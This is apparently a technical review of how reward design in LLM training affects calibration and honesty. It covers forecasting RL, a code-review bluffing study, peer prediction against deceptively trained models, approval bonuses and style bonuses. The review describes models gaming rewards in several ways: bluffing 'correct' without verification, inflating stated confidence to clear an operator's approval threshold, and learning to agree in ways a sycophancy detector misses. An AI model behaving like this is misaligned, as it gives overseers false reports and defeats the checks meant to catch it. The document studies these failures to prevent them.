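Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply thousands of questions whose outcomes are now known. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used such outcomes to build preference pairs. A model made two different forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from the market Polymarket, and they labelled the forecast closer to the outcome as preferred. If the event didn't happen, for example, a forecast of 4% was preferred to one of 8%. They then trained two 14-billion-parameter models on the pairs with DPO and tested them on 2,300 later questions.

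Each pair is judged by a single outcome, so in theory this training rewards rounding to 0% or 100%. Even so, the average Brier score improved from 0.212 to 0.197 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.221 to 0.200 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Copies trained on randomly labelled pairs scored 0.212 and 0.214, so most of the improvement came from learning from the outcomes. The forecasts did become bolder. The share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23% to 33%, while the share that missed by more than 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Some extra boldness would help if the original model was too cautious, which it may have been. The study doesn't report ECE, so it's unclear whether training made the forecasts too bold.

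Training on comparisons can also make a model's probabilities too spread out. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model whose predictions were already close to the true probabilities (KL divergence 0.025). Training with the Bradley-Terry loss raised the divergence to 0.43 in one run and 0.48 in another, while training on the outcomes themselves lowered it to 0.016. The Bradley-Terry models still identified the most likely outcome about 94% of the time, but they gave the other outcomes too much probability.

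A second study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used the negative Brier score as the reward. On ordinary questions, a model can gain from this reward by answering wrongly on purpose, unless right answers earn a bonus. Forecasting questions don't need the bonus because the question fixes the event and the model chooses only the probability.

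Standard GRPO nevertheless produced extreme overconfidence. Without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the step in which GRPO divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier contest, the reports were 70% and 100% on an event with a 70% chance. If half the forecasts in a group make each report, the forecasts of 100% score slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecasts an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1 in both cases. The forecasts of 100% then have an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes them more common. Without the division, their average advantage is −0.045. Every forecast in the group is scored on the same outcome, so the division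 removes the size of the gap and makes a proper score work like the earlier single-outcome contest.

Dropping the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%. Some replies then drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for this. They showed the model each question only once, because it could memorize the outcome and repeat it on a second pass. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early.

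The final models trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 computer-generated ones. These are the results for 1,265 later questions, with ReMax a related algorithm that also avoids the division:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
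| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small trained models were better calibrated than o1, a leading model of the time, and at least as accurate, but they were far less accurate than the market. In a simulation, the ReMax model still made $52 on $433 of bets, almost entirely on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

All proper scoring rules favor honest forecasts, but they may not work equally well in a short training run. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five of them in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events, changing only the reward between runs, and tested it on 965 others.

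| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, always forecasting 27%, the share of training events that happened, would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Calibration improved much more than the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, with AUROC rising by at most 0.026.

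Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it hardly penalizes errors in low forecasts. A proper score is a weighted average over decision thresholds, and this one gives a threshold of 10% roughly 1,300 times less weight than a threshold of 50%, so a forecast of 15% for an event with a 5% chance gets almost no penalty. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the best forecasts would have been low. The small differences among the other four rules are weak evidence that any one is better, since the main comparison used one training run per rule and repeat runs showed that such differences can change with the random seed.

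Later work applies the negative Brier score to other tasks. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict which business risks will materialize. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents that search for information about future events, and their forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a reward based on one outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened. It may also teach a model to fall back on how often such events usually occur.

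### When a program can be proved wrong but not right

A model that reviews code can support the verdict "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm the verdict "correct" in the same way. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study what a model learns when "correct" verdicts have to be rewarded without verification.

Suppose "correct" always earns 1 point, a working counterexample earns r points and a failed one earns nothing. On a buggy program, saying "correct" is a bluff that earns 1 for certain. If the model's counterexamples work 70% of the time, looking for one earns 0.7r on average. At r = 1.2 that is 0.84, so GRPO reinforces the bluff. At r = 2 it is 1.4, so GRPO reinforces the attempt. If b is the reward for the unchecked verdict and p is the success rate, attempts have the higher expected reward when

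pr/b > 1

Kalai and colleagues' abstention threshold has the same form, except that the certain reward goes to "I don't know" instead of to an unsupported claim.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Most of the runs used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. To earn the reward, the model could answer "it follows" without a proof, but had to support "it doesn't follow" with a list of every conclusion that does follow. Other runs used Python programs, or grade-school mathematics with a reward for abstaining. Honesty here means the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, or the equivalent in the other tasks. A run has collapsed if this share is 20% or less at the end.

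When pr/b was calculated from the success rate measured before training, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six of the seven combinations of model and task, there was also a ratio between 0.60 and 0.95 at which every run collapsed. The evidence is strongest for the puzzles. For each of the two code models, the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2, and there was only one run at each of those ratios.

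Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered. To find out why, the researchers built a control that rewarded the "doesn't follow" verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better attempts did not increase it. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four trained with random rewards collapsed. Training with the checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before bluffs could replace the attempts. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker stayed honest, and all nine with random rewards collapsed.

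Runs slightly above the threshold became less honest before they improved. The training set also contains correct programs, and at first the model calls some of them buggy. Correcting these errors makes it more likely to say "correct" about every program, including buggy ones. To a first approximation, an update therefore increases honesty only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where κ is the relative strength of this pull and p̃ is the success rate weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles on the right verdict for the correct programs. On the easier puzzles, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. On code, at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Training one code model on buggy programs alone removed the dip, but within 30 steps the model was calling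 every correct program buggy.

Raising the reward for counterexamples has a similar side effect. When the ratio pr/b was 2, the two code models still recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs, about the same as before training. When it was 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% and called more correct programs buggy, even though doing so earned nothing. A developer who wants honest reports of bugs can therefore set the reward for them too high as well as too low.

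Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for checked answers and cutting it once the success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three that used the lower reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

The collapsed models still held information about the right answers. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe to one model's activations to separate puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion doesn't. On ten collapsed versions of that model, the same probe still had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. This suggests that the models had learned to misreport the answer rather than forgotten how to find it. But the activations had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the "doesn't follow" puzzles, in line with the models' false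 answers. Someone using such a probe to catch bluffing would have to recalibrate it on puzzles with known answers.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

A long answer contains many claims, each with its own probability of being right. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to break its answer into separate claims and state its confidence in each. A program then searches for evidence and marks each claim as supported or not. These marks serve as the answer key, and the obvious next step is to add up the claims' Brier scores and use the total in the reward, much as RLCR uses a Brier score for short answers.

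GRPO compares whole replies, but two replies to the same request contain different claims. Suppose one biography makes three true claims, each with 95% confidence. Another makes two true claims at 95% and a false one at 30%. Their average Brier scores are 0.003 and 0.032, so GRPO reinforces the first biography, including its uniform confidence. The second scores worse because it contains an error, even though the low confidence in that claim was appropriate. Liu and Wang found that the calibration reward mostly followed the number of true claims. When they trained for accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the model's confidence values ended up above 0.9.

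They solve this by comparing two versions of the same answer. They sample four replies to a request and take the one with the worst Brier score. A larger model rewrites that reply's stated confidence, and the reasoning behind it, to match the evidence check. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Because the claims are unchanged, the comparison isolates the confidence. Leng and colleagues also built pairs that differed only in confidence, but they used raters' choices instead of an evidence check to decide which replies deserved high confidence.

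After this stage, the model trains with GRPO to make more true claims. The reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it doesn't directly change how the model states its confidence. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, a set of requests that tend to produce factual errors. All the rows start from the same model, which had already learned the format.

| Further training | True claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
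|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO, accuracy and weighted Brier score together | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO, weighted Brier score only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO on confidence pairs, then GRPO for accuracy | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The pairs made the model better at ranking its own claims, but didn't improve ECE and made the Brier score worse. The final model's Brier score is still slightly worse than the joint method's. Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight because a model can do well on the other two measures by always stating its average accuracy. This objection applies much more to ECE than to the Brier score.

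The way the pairs are built may explain the mixed result. The rewriting model raises confidence above 0.8 for supported claims and lowers it to nearly 0 for unsupported ones, so the preferred version is always the one closer to a single outcome. This rewards exaggeration, as the forecasting pairs do. Because this system deletes claims below 80% confidence, ranking claims well may matter most. But readers who see "70%" beside a claim also need that number to be accurate.

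Results on other data were mixed. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. The original model's confidence came from token probabilities instead of stated numbers, so the two ECE values aren't strictly comparable.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

When nobody can check any part of an answer, other answers to the same question may still provide evidence about it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this in a talk with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, while those who say 3 have no reason to expect others to say 4. A questioner who can't solve the puzzle could therefore look for the people who best predict everyone else's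 answers.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) bases its payment rule on the same asymmetry. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% say 4 and 70% say 3, when the typical predictions were 10% and 90%. Answering 4 earns log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, while answering 3 earns about −0.25. The minority answer earns more even though the questioner doesn't know which answer is right.

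Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a related method, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable answer B is from the question alone, then estimates it again after reading answer A. The model that wrote A earns

log P(B | A) − log P(B)

If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 50%, A scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If a misleading A lowers it from 20% to 10%, A scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up the scores. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score, because it only has to predict text, not judge which answer is right.

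Under this method, honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to each other. This means no model can expect to gain by misreporting its answer while the rest are honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The experts also have a reason to be honest, because the log score rewards accurate predictions. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for models with different priors. With enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population, the possible gain from lying becomes small, as long as there is a limit to how much their beliefs differ.

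A model is honest here if it reports its own answer, which may be false. If most models believe that the first Nobel Memorial Prize in economics dates from 1968, answering 1968 can help predict the other models' answers and earn a good score. The guarantee also covers only a model that lies alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion. In the talk, Qiu and colleagues add the problem of private knowledge. If a model knows something that the others don't, reporting it doesn't help predict their answers, so the reward gives it no reason to share it. They propose larger and more varied groups for both problems but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

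Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. DPO on 120,000 such pairs restored most of the lost accuracy. Scores from the expert, which had only 135 million parameters, worked better than direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion. But three of the four copies were honest, so truthful answers were in the majority. The same training hardly changed a Llama model that hadn't learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair honesty but not that it can make an ordinary model more accurate.

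The researchers also measured how well the scores for individual answers correlated with correctness:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the ordinary judge with the smallest models but worse with the larger ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it tended to score correct answers lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that misleading answers harm a weak expert's predictions more because it has to rely on the answer it reads, while a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone. The method therefore suits cases where the models under test are much stronger than any available judge. It identified deceptive answers from models 100 times the expert's size,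 while model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

The correlation with accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged scores by topic, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Reasoning may help an expert predict other answers more than a bare fact, such as a date, does. The method is therefore a poor choice for questions like the Nobel example.

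Shared errors and coordinated lies remain the main danger. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one or two participants were deceptive, and the results were unclear when three were. Models from different developers often learn from much the same text, so agreement among four models may provide far less independent evidence than agreement among four people.

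### Learning from two wrong answers

Comparisons can also carry information when every available answer is wrong. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is a better attempt than one of length 11. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers like these. The four tasks were finding shortest routes, filling in missing facts, writing biographies and answering commonsense questions. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was less wrong.

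GPT-4o's judgements were well above chance but far from reliable. When it compared two answers directly, it agreed with the researchers' measure of wrongness 62.4% of the time, after they discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When it graded each answer from 0 to 5 and the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps, agreement rose to 70.9%. Grading first and comparing afterwards gave better labels, partly because it let the researchers discard close calls.

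DPO on 4,000 pairs raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and lowered ECE by 0.044, on average, across the four tasks and several ways of choosing the pairs. Some results got worse, such as ECE on the missing-facts task, which rose from 0.235 to as much as 0.315. On the route task, one version raised accuracy from 14.2% to 30.3% and lowered ECE from 0.649 to 0.522. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 79% to 83%, so ECE fell because the model found more of the shortest routes.

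Across the training runs, the labels' accuracy had almost no correlation with the improvement in the model's accuracy or ECE. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice on the task rather than from learning which mistakes are worse. The test sets were also small, with roughly 40 to 60 questions per task. The researchers used the answer key to remove correct answers before building the pairs, which a developer without a key couldn't do.

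When correct answers are available, Yao and colleagues recommend training on both right-over-wrong and wrong-over-wrong pairs. Right-over-wrong pairs alone gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 13.4 percentage points, while an equal mix of the two gave the largest average reduction in ECE, 0.107. They suggest that a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't learn finer distinctions among its mistakes, and that these distinctions help it judge how confident to be in an answer.

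## Combining the signals: theory and experiments

A general assistant has to write poems as well as answer factual questions, so developers usually train it on more than one signal. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists three 2025 model families that combined checkers with learned reward models: QwQ, Kimi k1.5 and GLM-4.5V. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's training began with verifiable rewards and ended with supervised and preference-based stages that improved its use of language.

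The simplest way to combine the signals is to take a weighted sum. The effect on honesty depends on whether the preference score changes with the confidence the model states.

### A bonus for stated confidence

Suppose the reward contains a Brier term with weight w_C, and the preference score adds w_A for each unit of stated confidence c. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the part of the expected reward that depends on c is

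−w_C(c − p)² + w_A·c

and this is highest at

c = p + w_A/(2w_C)

With a weight of 1 on the Brier term and 0.2 on the bonus, a model that has a 60% chance of being right scores best by stating 70%. The extra ten points raise its expected Brier penalty by 0.01 and its bonus by 0.02. Even a tiny bonus has some effect, because the Brier penalty is nearly flat around the honest report while the bonus rises steadily. Lovén and colleagues derive a general version of this formula for bonuses of other shapes, and prove that a scoring rule stays strictly proper under a smooth bonus only if the bonus is the same for every report.

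With a learned reward model, the bonus per unit is the slope of its average score against stated confidence. Leng and colleagues found reward models that scored the same reply higher when it came with a high confidence rating, so a positive slope is realistic. If the slope were constant, which is unlikely in a real reward model, every report would rise by the same ten points, and a developer who knew the weights could subtract them again. The exception is reports that started above 90%, which would all become 100%, so the developer couldn't recover their original values.

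A developer also can't offset the bonus just by making the Brier term much heavier. If the Brier weight far exceeds the reward for a right answer, the model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The developer has to raise the Brier weight and that reward together, which amounts to shrinking the preference score. The choice of scoring rule also matters a little. Under the log score with the same weights, the 60% model would state about 65%, and the inflation would shrink to zero near 0% and 100%.

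In deployment the bonus often depends on a threshold. For example, an operator might let a coding agent proceed with an edit only if it reports at least 80% confidence. Let the Brier weight be 1 and let b be the agent's bonus for approval. An agent with a 60% chance of success earns no bonus if it is honest. Reporting 80% raises its expected Brier penalty by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, so it gains by inflating whenever b is above 0.04. It never gains by reporting 70%, which adds a penalty without winning approval. At b = 0.05, every agent with a chance between about 58% and 80% reports exactly 80%, and the operator can no longer tell them apart.

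The operator can respond by requiring a higher reported chance of success. If she wants to approve only actions with at least an 80% chance of success, and b is 0.01, Lovén and colleagues show that she should require a report of at least 0.8 + √0.01, or 90%. Agents whose estimates are between 80% and 90% then gain by reporting 90%, while those with estimates below 80% don't. She approves the right actions even though many of the reports are false. Once b exceeds 0.04, the threshold would have to be above 100%, so no threshold works.

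The "trilemma" in the paper's title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its honest confidence and win approval. This is close to true by definition, because the most useful action sometimes has an honest chance of success below the level needed for approval. The formulas are more informative for a developer, because they give the size of bonus at which lying starts to earn more reward than honesty. The paper also bounds how much data is needed to detect the lie. About 600 checked answers at one confidence level are enough to detect a ten-point exaggeration with error rates of 5%, and about 2,400 are enough for a five-point one.

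Lovén and colleagues tested the threshold case with best-of-N selection. Qwen2.5 7B answered each of 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming 32 times for each of five random seeds. The researchers used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence, and selected the answer with the highest sum of Brier reward and approval bonus. They tested 540 configurations, combining six sample sizes, six bonus weights, three thresholds and the five seeds, using the same 16,000 answers throughout.

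Without a bonus, selecting the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier score compared with taking a single answer. A bonus worth four times the Brier weight made the score 41% worse than selection without a bonus. Reported confidences also bunched just above the 70% threshold. On questions where the model's real success rate was below that threshold, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Choosing among the answers at random did not produce this bunching. Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B showed the same pattern.

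This is weaker evidence than 540 configurations might suggest. A procedure that maximizes a formula with a bonus for clearing 70% will pick answers that clear 70%. The selection also used the answer key, which a model doesn't have when it states its confidence, and no model learned from the reward. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether PPO or DPO would produce the same inflation. Their theory gives a reason to doubt it when the threshold is sharp, because a slightly inflated report then gains nothing, so a model that starts out honest may stay honest unless it sometimes tries a report above the threshold. They also had to abandon verbalized confidence, because the model stated 100% confidence for 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence for all the others.

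### A bonus for style

A developer can prevent this inflation by removing the confidence statement before the reward model scores the reply, as PPO-C does. The preference score then doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly remains the model's best strategy. But the score can still change which answer the model gives.

Under RLCR, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p² if the model states its confidence honestly. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and earns no style bonus, while another has a 50% chance and earns a bonus of 0.2. The first has an expected reward of 0.36, and the second has 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that is less likely to be right and stating its honest confidence of 50%.

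In the Nobel example, 1969 is worth 0.36 and 1968 is worth 0.16. If raters like the detail about the bank's anniversary enough to add more than 0.20, the model earns the most reward by answering 1968 and saying that it is 40% sure. Calibration measures would not reveal the problem, because such answers would be right 40% of the time. Similarly, a model trained with a bonus for agreeing with the user could endorse a user's mistake and accurately report low confidence in it. The low confidence would warn an attentive user, but the answer would still be sycophantic.

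Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward can make this trade more tempting on hard questions. With the correctness reward alone, a style bonus changes the answer if it exceeds the difference between the two chances of being right. Under RLCR it has to exceed the difference between their squares:

| Chances of being right | Bonus that changes the answer, correctness only | Bonus that changes the answer, RLCR |
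|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Under the correctness reward, a bonus of 0.05 would therefore not change the model's choice in any of the three cases, but under RLCR it would determine the choice in the hardest case. Whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%, RLCR gives less protection than the correctness reward. A developer who mixes style into RLCR should check for lost accuracy, especially on difficult questions.

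### Counting preferences only among correct answers

One way to limit the damage is to give the style bonus only to answers that pass the check. In the example above, an answer with a 50% chance of being right then gets an expected bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Its expected reward falls from 0.45 to 0.35, just below the 0.36 of the better answer. Reporting honest confidence still earns the highest expected reward, because the bonus for a right answer doesn't depend on the confidence stated. The protection is only partial, since any bonus above 0.22 would again favor the worse answer.

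*ORPG* (2026) uses this kind of gate for the length of mathematical solutions, counting length only among the correct replies in a group. The method also prioritizes correctness when the two objectives conflict. A preference score could replace length, although the mathematics experiment did not use one.

The gate is only as good as the checker. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems, most of which have answers that are awkward to match automatically. They compared rule-based programs with a reward model specialized in mathematics, which counted as accepting an answer if it scored above a cutoff:

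| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible rules | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, low cutoff | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high cutoff | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rules seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones, while the reward model accepts many wrong answers at a low cutoff. Tao and colleagues found that blending the two scores made training unstable. Their method, HERO, instead uses the rules to sort answers into two bands and the reward model only to rank answers within each band. For example, answers that fail the check might score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers that pass between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as the bands don't overlap, no rejected answer can outscore an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

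On hard-to-verify problems, Qwen3 4B reached 66.3% accuracy with HERO, compared with 57.1% with the rules alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. This is good evidence that a learned score can add useful information to a strict check. It is weaker evidence about human preferences. Developers mostly train mathematical reward models on problems with known answers, so HERO's score may reflect mathematical quality more than people's taste.

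The bands also don't guarantee that the model will choose the answer most likely to be right. They reward every right answer more than every wrong one, but the model has to choose before its answer is checked. With the bands above, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + 0.05 if it always ranks first in its band, and p − 0.05 if it always ranks last. The model could therefore earn more reward by giving up almost ten percentage points of accuracy for a better rank.

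When every answer in a group fails the check, the reward model's scores alone determine which ones training reinforces. Tao and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a model trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from that group. Yao and colleagues' work on wrong-over-wrong pairs supports them if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that are closer to the truth. If it gives higher scores to answers that are only more convincing, training could produce errors like the persuasive ones in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Narrow bands don't help here, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in score have as much effect as large ones.

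Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when a developer adds rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose two replies can each earn one point for correctness and one for style. If the first reply earns both points and the second earns none, their advantages are +1 and −1. If the first earns only the correctness point and the second still earns none, the advantages are the same. GDPO standardizes each reward separately before adding them, so a reply that wins on both gets twice the advantage of one that wins only on correctness. It outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. Standardizing a Brier term can be risky, however, because in Turtel and colleagues' forecasting runs, dividing Brier rewards by their standard deviation pushed forecasts toward 0% and 100%.

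A developer can also use only one signal for each question. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a system for models that handle images as well as text. It sends questions with definite answers to a rule-based checker and open-ended requests to a reward model, so a style bonus can't outweigh a right answer on the questions the checker handles. But the same network learns from both kinds of request, so a habit of sounding certain or agreeable that is rewarded on open-ended requests might carry over to factual questions.

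Few studies have trained one model on both preference scores and answer checks and then measured its calibration or sycophancy. Tao and colleagues report accuracy, and *GDPO* focuses on how well the model meets its several objectives. Sahoo's experiment comes closer because it rewarded sycophancy and measured calibration, but its reward did not include an answer check. To repair calibration after training, Sahoo fitted a correction to the models' output probabilities. This cut ECE by 40% to 64% and left the sycophancy-trained model with an ECE of 0.042. Such a correction changes only the confidence, so it can't fix a wrong answer that the model gives because training favored style. Predictions about inflated confidence and worse answers under mixed rewards therefore rest mainly on theory and on experiments with the separate parts.

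### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

If the main worry is sycophancy, a developer can keep the preference score and subtract something for agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic. It applies only when the user holds a false belief and the reply endorses it:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. Training with this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within either group of replies, so the model still learns which corrections raters prefer.

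When 73% of raters prefer agreement and all agreeing replies are equally good, the penalty is about 1, the same as the reward tilt. When the replies vary in quality, the average tilt can be a poor guide to the penalty. In the earlier example, where 80% of the agreeing replies are polished and the rest are absurd, the average tilt is −0.12, so a penalty would seem unnecessary. But the formula gives a penalty of 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 5, because stronger training shifts the model toward the polished replies.

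This penalty only preserves the starting rate of agreement. A model that endorsed the user's mistake 30% of the time before preference training will still do so 30% of the time afterwards. A developer who wants fewer errors needs a larger penalty or a reward for the truth. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts, which holds agreement at its starting rate on average.

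Both versions need to know when the user is wrong and when a reply agrees. An answer key can settle whether the user is wrong on factual questions. Agreement is harder to detect, because a reply can endorse a belief by what it chooses to mention, without ever saying "you're right". Suppose a detector misses one agreeing reply in ten, and these subtle endorsements earn the same reward as the open ones. The model starts at 30% agreement, and the detector triggers a penalty of 1 on the endorsements it catches:

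| Optimization pressure β | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with the imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 33% |
| 2 | 76% | 41% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% |

The detector mostly works under light training. Under heavy training, the model learns to agree in ways the detector misses, so a test with only light training could make the detector look much safer than it is.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports the general approach, but it doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

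### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

Training on preferences corrupts stated confidence when the same reward covers both the answer and the confidence. Lovén and colleagues suggest using separate components, one to choose the action and a critic to report its chance of success. The critic is rewarded only by Brier score, so it has no incentive to inflate its estimates. However, it needs as much information about the chance of success as the component that acts, and even modest errors matter near a threshold. If its estimates are off by a small amount σ, its calibration loss grows only with σ², but the share of risky actions it wrongly allows grows with σ.

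*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* makes a similar separation within one network. Its method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training assigns the correctness reward to the tokens before the marker and a confidence reward to those after it.

This also means, beyond what the paper itself argues, that even an overweighted Brier term can't reward deliberately wrong answers, because only correctness counts for the answer tokens. A developer could likewise apply a preference score to the answer alone, so that it would not directly reward higher stated confidence. The score's style bonus could still lead the model to a worse answer.

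The paper's own argument for separation is that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. In an overconfident model, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. The derivation holds the model's accuracy fixed when it calculates the effect on calibration, so it leaves out how higher accuracy reduces overconfidence. It also doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which concerns the best possible policy and not the steps toward it.

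The researchers trained Qwen3 8B, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. The models in this table all state their confidence in words or numbers:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO's rewards without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

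Separate updates clearly helped with DCPO's own rewards, but RLCR came closer to DCPO than the paper's emphasis on a trade-off suggests. RLCR's ECE was only 0.011 higher than DCPO's, and its accuracy was less than a point below GRPO's when both had to state their confidence. Without that requirement, GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy, so asking for confidence seems to account for more of the lost accuracy than the Brier term does.

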